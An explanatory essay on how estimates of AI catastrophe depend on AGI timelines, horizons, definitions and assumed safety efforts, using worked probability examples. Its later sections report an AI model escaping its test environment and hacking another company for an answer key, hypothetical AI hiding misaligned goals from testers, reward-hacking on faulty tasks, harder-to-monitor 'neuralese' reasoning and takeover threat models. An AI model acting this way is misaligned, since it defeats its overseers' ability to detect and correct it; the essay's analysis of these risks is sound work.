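# How moderate estimates of AI catastrophe depend on timelines, safety work and coordination

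## What does a researcher's single risk figure leave unsaid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people who study its dangers have estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. People usually call this probability P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Online forum members were using the phrase by 2009, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

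Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from almost zero to almost one. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Many estimates fall in between. A moderate estimate is one between roughly 5% and 50%. It is moderate only compared with those extremes, since even the low end means a one-in-twenty chance of disaster for everyone.

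Moderate estimates are common among specialists in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They also come from people who build the systems. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10–20% in August 2026, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, said 20% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the median.

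People ask researchers for risk figures because governments, funders and the researchers themselves must decide how much effort the danger deserves. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, notes that no standard method exists for producing the number. Each person makes a judgement based on the speed of development, the difficulty of alignment, the quality of governance and the ways things might fail. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". The columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that people also predict things to make small talk, get attention and build a reputation.

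### Event, horizon, arrival and response

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted the post and described the calls for regulation that followed, including one for an international treaty.

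Hubinger's sentence is unusually exact. Harford explains that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wants forecasters to give an event that others can check and a deadline, and Hubinger gave both. But he didn't say when he expects AI capable of killing everyone to arrive, or what he expects people to do about it in the meantime. A weather forecast can leave out such details, but a forecast about AI needs them because people are building it and partly choose how fast they go and what precautions they take.

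A probability with an event and a deadline is a complete forecast that two people could bet on, but a reader needs the other two items to compare it with someone else's or to know what would lower it. Most published figures leave out more than Hubinger's did. The table lists four of them and takes the wording for Amodei's and Bengio's from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

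| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Horizon | Arrival of AGI | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | not stated | not stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | not stated | 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade | not stated |
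| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The size of a risk figure depends most on which event it refers to. Extinction means that no humans are left. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens and cannot be stopped. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that anyone who tried to stop such systems would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Humans might survive a takeover. An existential catastrophe is broader still, covering human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

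The last phrase is hard to define. The forum post *quick polls on agi doom* points out that many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would count a world where AI rules and human welfare rises quickly as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its larger prospects for good. Many other people would call that world a success. Jhrosenberg, a survey designer, recounts in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* interviewing experts and still struggling to write a test that would settle whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had come about. Some studies use a much lower threshold. For the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to make an outcome catastrophic, so a 20% estimate from that study is hardly comparable to a 20% estimate from Bengio.

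An estimate's horizon is the period within which the catastrophe must happen to count. A longer horizon can raise the figure but not lower it, since it includes everything the shorter one did. Harford reports that AI systems in a forecasting project Tetlock is now involved in put the chance of an AI disaster that kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% covers roughly a century, while Hubinger's nearly identical figure covers a decade, so the two disagree a good deal about how dangerous the next ten years are. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

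An AI system cannot take over before it is built, so a risk estimate for a given date depends on the person's timeline, meaning their probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. Somebody who thinks AGI is very dangerous but forty years off will give a low figure for catastrophe by 2036 and a high one for catastrophe by 2100. Some questions remove the timeline by assuming that the technology exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure of 50%, also assuming that someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human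 ability. Lists of P(doom) figures include Irving's 50% alongside estimates that don't make this assumption.

### How one figure averages over different futures

Irving's number is a conditional estimate, which is the probability of catastrophe given that some stated condition is true. To form one, a person considers only the futures in which the condition holds and estimates what share of them end badly. The usual notation is a vertical bar for "given", as in P(catastrophe | AGI by 2030).

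The law of total probability connects conditional estimates to an overall figure. Divide the future into cases that cannot overlap and that leave nothing out. Multiply the chance of each case by the risk within it, then add up the results. With two cases, a well-managed transition to AGI and a badly managed one, the formula is:

P(catastrophe) = P(well managed) × P(catastrophe | well managed) + P(badly managed) × P(catastrophe | badly managed)

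Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the transition to advanced AI is managed well and a 70% chance that it is managed badly. The researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it is managed well and 25% if it is managed badly. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 300 are well managed, and 15 of those end in catastrophe. The other 700 are badly managed, and 175 of those end in catastrophe. The total is 190 in 1,000, so the researcher's P(doom) is 19%.

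If the same researcher then reads some encouraging political news and raises the chance of good management to 60%, the sum becomes 0.60 × 5% plus 0.40 × 25%, or 3% + 10% = 13%. The published figure has dropped by almost a third. The researcher's views about the technical problem have not changed, and neither have the 5% and the 25%, but someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that alignment had turned out easier than the researcher feared.

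Matching figures can be just as misleading. A second researcher might think good management 90% likely but expect it to help less, putting the risk at 15% if the transition goes well and 55% if it does not. The total is 13.5% plus 5.5%, the same 19% as the first researcher's. But if good management became certain, the first researcher's figure would fall to 5% and the second's only to 15%, because the first worries mostly about institutions and the second about the technology itself.

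The step from 19% to 13% assumes that the additional well-managed futures are as safe as the original ones. But transitions may tend to be well managed when AGI comes late or alignment proves easy. In that case, the 5% estimate is low partly because of good luck, and a government that imposed good management in an unlucky world would reduce the risk by less. The effect of an intervention is how much the risk changes when somebody makes a thing happen, not when we merely observe that it has happened. The 20-percentage-point gap between the two conditional estimates equals that effect only if nothing else differs between the two groups of futures.

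### Whether the figure already includes the rescue

Published figures omit people's response to the danger more often than any other factor. That response includes safety research, regulation and a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development by laboratories, governments or both. A slowdown is a real possibility. According to Maxwell, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to prepare measures for one.

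A forecaster can treat efforts to prevent catastrophe in two ways. An all-things-considered estimate averages over every condition, including the efforts the forecaster expects people to make. A no-effort baseline is the probability of catastrophe if nobody works to prevent it, or if some named group doesn't. For anyone who thinks prevention helps, the baseline is higher, sometimes by a lot. The same forecaster can consistently give an all-things-considered estimate of 15% and a no-effort baseline of 50%.

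News reports easily confuse a researcher's overall risk estimate with an estimate that assumes no safeguards. Hubinger wrote "I personally think it is >10%", with no condition attached, so he probably meant his overall estimate. Maxwell paraphrased him as giving a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards", which would make the figure a baseline. If that paraphrase were right, Hubinger's overall estimate would be lower than 10%, since some safeguards may well be developed. But if his post means what it appears to mean, his estimate without safeguards is higher than his overall one.

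The wording of a question can change a risk estimate considerably. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030 under two assumptions. Under business as usual, they put 18 of the 24 above a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming practical countermeasures, they put five above it. The same people judged the same risks over the same years, so the change comes from the assumed response, though the bar for "catastrophic" was low and the result may not carry over to extinction. The effect of wording is less clear for the audience at a Harvard event, who gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists that word among several likely reasons for the gap between the audience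 and the researchers, along with the audience having chosen to come.

An all-things-considered estimate of P(doom) takes account of what people do about AI risk, but it combines the effects of their actions into one number, so readers can't see what the forecaster assumed. This partly supports a complaint from one reader of King's essay, that P(doom) "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk" and therefore sounds like a constant of nature. A forecast can also be reflexive, meaning that its publication or its author's actions change the event forecast. Hubinger's job is to prevent the event whose probability he announced, so his number is partly a forecast of how well he and his colleagues will do.

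Hinton's use of the phrase "all-things-considered" can also cause confusion. In June 2024 he gave a figure above 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view, by which he meant that he had allowed for other experts' opinions. Someone could do that without allowing for people's efforts to reduce the risk, or allow for those efforts without deferring to other experts.

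### Christiano's three figures

In March 2023 a widely read list of P(doom) estimates had Christiano at 10–20%. In early May a newspaper headline had him at 50%. He had not become three times as worried in six weeks. People had been misreading numbers that he gave on a podcast, and in late April, when he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, he published separate answers to several versions of the question. Three of them stand out:

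- 22% for an AI takeover;
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, by which he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete;
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years.

The three figures overlap. The 22% for takeover combines a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that do. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The 46% is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, those 9 points, and 15 more for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made in a hurry. Takeover therefore accounts for less than half of the largest figure, and a newspaper could accurately have reported either 20% or 46% as Christiano's estimate of "doom".

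When a reader asked, Christiano confirmed that his figures were all-things-considered estimates that allowed for people doing their best to prevent disaster. His estimate of takeover risk without such efforts was more than twice as high. His ten-year period begins when powerful AI exists, so comparing his 20% with Hubinger's figure for the "next decade" requires an assumption about when powerful AI will arrive. He stated no time limit for the takeover figure. Asked about this, he said that nearly all of the risk fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish risk in that period from risk overall.

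Christiano wrote that his numbers were best guesses, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. He said readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure would separate 20% from 30%. Half of one, on a natural reading, leaves a choice among roughly 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, and on that scale all three of his headline figures round to 30%. The 46% is still larger than the 22%, because the 22% is part of it. But a gap of five or ten points between two people's estimates is smaller than the day-to-day variation Christiano described in his own. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

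These figures date from April 2023, and Christiano has since become much more pessimistic. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%.

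## How does the expected arrival date of AGI enter the figure?

When an estimate has a deadline, as Hubinger's does, futures in which AGI comes too late add nothing to the total, so the law of total probability reduces to one product:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AGI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date | AGI by that date)

The risk of an AGI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that AGI arrives by then multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it does. Somebody who sees a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 therefore cannot consistently put the risk of an AGI catastrophe by 2036 above 30%. A reader who knows a forecaster's timeline can also divide the overall risk by the chance of arrival to find the risk given arrival. If we treat Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and suppose he gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the decade, he must put the risk given arrival at 20%. If he thinks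 arrival is 90% likely, the risk given arrival is only about 11%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One well-known estimate gives the chance of arrival as a separate number. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power nobody intended them to have. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see it.

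Carlsmith had in mind "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. He deliberately made this standard looser than AGI to include weaker systems, so an APS system need not match people at nearly everything.

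He split the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 equally likely futures remain after each premise.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
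| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 208 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

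The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith gives as roughly 5%.

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility was his own forecast, and he spent little of the report on it. He pointed to a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolated from trends in machine learning and estimated a chance of more than 65% of "transformative" AI by 2070. He also cited a 2017 survey of AI experts but warned that their answers were inconsistent. They gave a median chance of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".

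His other five numbers concern what happens once the technology is feasible. He put strong incentives to build it at 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many jobs, and left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised programs do the work instead. He expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build but was much less sure about one that only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, so he settled on 40% for the difficulty of alignment. He put trillion-dollar damage at 65% because he was pessimistic about careless developers and international coordination, but thought smaller accidents would probably provide some warning. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of humanity permanently losing control, and he gave that further step 40%. He said he had not thought very much about the final number,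 95%.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold all of this "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises.

### Taking arrival out of the calculation

Dividing Carlsmith's total of 5.1% by his 65% probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070 gives 7.9%, which is the risk if they do. If his other estimates stay the same, the total is 7.5% at a 95% probability of feasibility, 3.2% at 40%, and 0.8% at 10%. Shorter timelines could therefore raise the total by about half at most, because he already puts feasibility at 65%, while much longer ones could reduce it almost to nothing.

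However, companies might be able to build APS systems but see little reason to, so the premise about incentives also affects whether such systems arrive. Among the 520 futures in which the systems are feasible and the incentives are strong, 51 end in catastrophe, or just under 10%. The risk given arrival is therefore about 8% if arrival means only that the systems are feasible, and about 10% if it also requires strong incentives to build them.

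By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase, since certainty about feasibility would have raised the original estimate only to 7.9%. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained that his original numbers implied he would feel about 92% sure that everything would be fine if machines that outdid humans in science, strategy and persuasion appeared. He actually expected to be much more frightened. If he kept the probability of feasibility at 65%, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 15% once the systems are feasible, about double the original.

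He blamed a habit of underrating dangers that still seem remote, and used GPT-6, which did not yet exist, as an example. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and puts the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is then 42%. Asked years in advance, though, the same person may not feel the danger and may say 20% instead of 50%, which lowers the overall estimate to 18%. If GPT-6 then turns out to be scary smart, their estimate will jump to 50%, even though they had expected such a model.

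Carlsmith himself raised the objection that someone with a phobia of flying knows a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but should not raise their estimate beforehand. He decided to trust his future reaction anyway, because his future self will have seen far more of the technology. That is reasonable, but the essay's case for the higher figure depends on a prediction about his own feelings. Someone who thinks fear is a poor guide to danger could accept his arithmetic and still keep the estimate at 8%.

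A rising estimate can also be consistent. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, the passengers will see a sign at the one-mile mark. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death at the start is 8%. If they pass the one-mile mark and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. They could have predicted that rise with 80% confidence, and they have learned nothing about how big the waterfall is. An estimate for 2070 can rise in the same way if AI improves on schedule, but with Carlsmith's original numbers this explains a rise from 5% to 8% at most.

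Carlsmith gave a more recent figure in November 2025, when he left for a job at Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. He didn't say by when, whereas his 2022 estimate stopped at 2070 and covered only power-seeking AI, so readers can't tell from the two statements whether his view of the danger had changed.

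### How much of the disagreement is about arrival?

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Carlsmith published twelve of the responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column of the table shows each reviewer's total divided by their probability that APS systems become feasible.

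| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Implied risk if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
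| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. Wallace thinks the AI systems in question are unlikely to be feasible by 2070 but would be quite dangerous if they were, while the engineer expects them to be feasible and is not very worried. If a laboratory showed tomorrow that it could build such a system, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 20% and the engineer's would barely change. Wallace's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's original 5%, but it would be 13% if Wallace used Carlsmith's 65% probability that the systems will be feasible.

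Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all expected longer timelines, and this was among their main objections to the report. Across the whole group, though, differences in expected arrival date explain rather little of the variation in total risk. The highest estimate for feasibility is only about ten times the lowest, whereas the highest estimate of total risk is millions of times the lowest. Thorstad thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did, yet put the risk at one in five million. Nanda and Lifland used the same 65% for feasibility as Carlsmith and estimated the total risk at 9% and 30% respectively.

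Timelines affect the risk estimate more when it covers a nearer date. In the discussion below the reviews, Kokotajlo gave APS systems a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and Carlsmith gave them about 20%. Kokotajlo thought the gap made little practical difference, but Carlsmith thought it could well affect decisions. The arithmetic supports Carlsmith. If both accepted a 7.9% risk given arrival, with any catastrophe following quickly, Kokotajlo's estimate for 2070 would be 6.1% and Carlsmith's 5.1%, which are practically the same. For 2030, Kokotajlo's would be 4.0% and Carlsmith's 1.6%.

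How AGI is defined can matter as much as when it is expected to arrive. Carlsmith (2023) reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the company Good Judgment had put his premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and only a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. The two answers are compatible because AGI is the higher bar, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap. Replacing the superforecasters' APS number with their AGI number in his calculation would halve the result.

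The superforecasters put the overall risk by 2070 at 1%, well below Carlsmith's 5%, even though they were more confident than he was about AGI's arrival. Most of the difference came from the later premises. For example, they gave a 5% chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, while he gave 40%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far success on short-range questions carries over to a question about 2070.

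When asked separately about AGI, the same group gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This is higher than the 1% estimate partly because it takes AGI's arrival as given. If every catastrophe in the 1% required AGI, dividing by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 would give 2.5%. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the extra 130 years and the different wording.

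### Two contests that assumed AGI by 2070

The Future Fund, a charity linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, estimated AGI's arrival and its danger separately. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Nick Beckstead and colleagues, offered up to $1.5 million for an analysis that changed the fund's mind. They gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI is developed by 2070, they estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed through loss of control of AGI.

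The fund offered separate prizes for changing each number. An essay that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, as would one that moved the 20% for 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%. An entrant who persuaded the fund that AGI was further off than it had believed could therefore win without addressing whether AGI was dangerous.

Beckstead found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable but the total "perhaps somewhat low", and his own estimate was 15%. That figure is more comparable to Carlsmith's 8%, which assumes the technology becomes feasible, than to his published 5%, which includes the chance that it never does. Carlsmith's revised estimate, more than 15% given feasibility, is about the same as Beckstead's.

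Beckstead also described how he spread the probability of AGI over the century, so the chance of its arrival can be included in the estimate again. He put about twice as much probability on each year at the start as at the end. Combined with his 60% chance of AGI by 2100, this implies a roughly 40% chance by 2070. Multiplying that by 15% gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2070. If Beckstead had become certain that AGI would arrive by then, the 6% would have risen to 15%, while his answer to the contest question could have stayed the same.

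FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead warned that the fund would probably never pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes and nearly the same questions. The judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their estimates for existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. That is the full range of moderate estimates, and none of it comes from doubt about whether AGI will arrive by 2070, because the judges had to assume that it would.

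Open Philanthropy awarded a first prize on each of the two subjects. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting such AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument from human evolution that AI capabilities will suddenly outrun alignment. Another entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimated that, given AGI by 2070, the risk from loss of control was about 6% and the risk from all AGI-related catastrophes was about 12%, so the figure depends on which disasters are counted even when the arrival date is fixed.

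Both contests set a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2069 and destroyed humanity's prospects in 2090, that would count toward Beckstead's 15% but not Carlsmith's 5%, which required the whole sequence to finish by 2070. The same person could therefore consistently give the contests a higher probability than they would get by taking an estimate like Carlsmith's and dividing it by the probability that AGI arrives by the deadline.

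### Calendar deadlines and clocks that start at AGI

Suppose a researcher thinks AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would follow too quickly for the delay to matter. News of faster progress then raises the researcher's probability of AGI by 2036 from 30% to 70%, by 2070 from 80% to 95%, and of AGI ever arriving from 98% to 99%. The researcher still puts the risk from AGI at 20%. Whether the published figure changes depends on its horizon.

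| Risk of catastrophe | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 6% | 14% |
| By 2070 | 16% | 19% |
| At any time | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Within ten years of AGI, given that it arrives | 20% | 20% |

The figure for 2036 more than doubles because most of the probability that moved to earlier dates had been on AGI arriving after 2036. The figure with no horizon hardly changes because it already included AGI arriving in 2050 or 2090. The last figure covers a period that begins only when AGI exists, so an earlier arrival date alone cannot change it.

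A catastrophe might take years to unfold, which makes the risk before a near deadline even more sensitive to timelines. If the 20% risk were spread evenly over the ten years after AGI, and AGI arrived in 2033, only three of those years would fall before 2036, accounting for 6 of the 20 percentage points. If AGI arrived in 2028, eight years and 16 points would fall before 2036. Earlier arrival thus makes the dangerous period more likely to begin before the deadline and increases how much of it falls before then.

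Hubinger's figure for the next decade should therefore rise whenever his timeline shortens, even if he learns nothing new about alignment. Irving's 50% assumes superintelligence, and Christiano's 20% is for mass death within ten years of powerful AI, so neither should rise just because timelines shorten. Unlike his 2023 figures, Christiano's 2026 estimate of about 10% for takeover in the next year includes a forecast that AI capable of a takeover will exist within that year. His greater alarm may therefore partly reflect a change in when he expects such AI to arrive.

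Estimates with a fixed deadline also change as time passes. Carlsmith takes another example from Grace, about a long drive planned for three o'clock that might still be cancelled. The chance of an accident that day rises as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then falls during the drive as less road remains. A risk estimate for 2070 could likewise rise until AGI arrives, then fall with each year that goes well. If the estimate is instead for "within the next decade", its deadline moves forward a year every year.

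An estimate that covers a period starting when AGI arrives can still rise when timelines shorten, if the forecaster thinks early AGI is more dangerous. Carlsmith allowed for this to some extent in his 40% for the difficulty of alignment, noting that fifty years is a long time to make progress.

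## Is catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives sooner?

Many alignment researchers think a world that gets AGI in 2028 would cope worse than one that gets it in 2045. A researcher who puts the risk from AGI at 20% regardless of the date is assuming that both would cope equally well. Researchers can include the difference in an estimate with the law of total probability, by estimating the risk for each period in which AGI might arrive, multiplying it by the probability that AGI arrives then, and adding the results.

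Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% if AGI arrives before 2030, 15% if it arrives in the 2030s and 10% if it arrives later. If they give those periods probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, their overall estimate is 6% + 6% + 4% = 16%. If news of faster progress then changes the probabilities to 60%, 25% and 15%, the estimate rises to about 23%. The estimate has no deadline, so the whole increase comes from the belief that early AGI is more dangerous. Someone with the opposite belief, who swapped the 30% and the 10%, would lower their estimate from 20% to about 14% after the same news.

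### What extra years could buy

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the second-highest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's premises. He leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said he thinks a few months would probably be too short to align superintelligence. Adding people can't speed up some research, because each step needs the result of the last.

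His main reason is that failures can stay hidden. The interviewer described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key, and asked why developers couldn't keep fixing such problems as they appear. Kokotajlo replied that a very capable AI might realise its goals differ from the ones its developers wanted and hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers would get no warning to act on.

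He also expects delays to add up. Between today's models and superintelligence there may be several new designs, each with many training runs, and developers may have to stop and redo some of them. Four three-month halts would add up to a year. Safety can also slow development. Current models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can inspect. A model that passed its internal representations forward directly, in what researchers call "neuralese", might be five times as efficient but much harder to monitor, so a cautious developer would have to forgo it. Developers in a hurry also leave faulty exercises in their training data, including programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

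More time clearly helps developers fix faulty data and repeat training runs. It helps less with hidden failures, because ten years of ordinary testing will not expose an AI that behaves well whenever it might be under test. To detect such an AI, researchers need to invent ways of reading a model's goals from its internal workings, and nobody knows how long that will take.

If AGI arrived early, the alignment field would also be smaller and would have done less research. A field of 1,000 researchers growing by 20% a year would do about 3,600 person-years of work in three years and about 26,000 in ten, which is seven times as much research in roughly three times as long. But the number of people making AI more capable grows too, and many people take up alignment because AGI looks close, so the field might hardly grow if everyone believed AGI was forty years off.

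Governments also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. Kokotajlo points out that even when AIs think 100 times as fast as people, society will still depend partly on humans who think at their usual speed, although AI assistants will help them. But governments might not use a longer wait, because they often act only after they have seen a danger. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that view, governments would learn little from ten more years of weak AI.

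Security at AI companies is the most immediate worry. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in another interview that security experts at the major companies think the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already and could take what it wanted. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that China could steal a superintelligent system while its developers were still improving it, and that the developers would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He wants companies to pause improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also concludes that poor security makes it harder to stop after discovering that a system is dangerous. Still, a later AGI would be safer in this respect only if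 companies spent the extra years on security, and spies would be improving their methods during those years too.

### What waiting could make worse

Kokotajlo raises a problem with his own proposal for a slowdown, which is that computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. If countries stopped just short of AI that can improve itself, and their agreement later collapsed, they might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The race would then go faster than if they had never stopped.

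The same thing could happen without an agreement. Suppose AGI is delayed by a missing idea rather than a lack of hardware. A company that has the idea in 2045 could run far more copies of its AGI, and far more experiments, than one that has it in 2028. The later company's AI might go from human level to far beyond it in weeks instead of years. A late arrival is dangerous in this way only if hardware becomes plentiful before the idea is found, and not if AGI is late because chips stay scarce.

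More companies may also be able to build AGI if it arrives later, as chips get cheaper and methods spread, and three developers could agree on precautions more easily than thirty. Whether having fewer developers lowers a risk estimate depends on which outcome is being estimated. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, "just unconditional", and the chance of any catastrophic outcome at about 50%. The other 15 percentage points include authoritarian takeovers and other abuses of power. Having only a few developers might reduce the first figure but add to those 15 points. Kokotajlo is concerned enough about such abuses to want several companies in several countries to reach similar capabilities.

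The most important argument against waiting is that much alignment work may become possible only once capable AI exists, because researchers need such systems to study and could also use them to do the research. Häggström thinks the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is the hope that better AI will solve alignment for them. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The AIs would therefore have to find a solution while rapidly improving.

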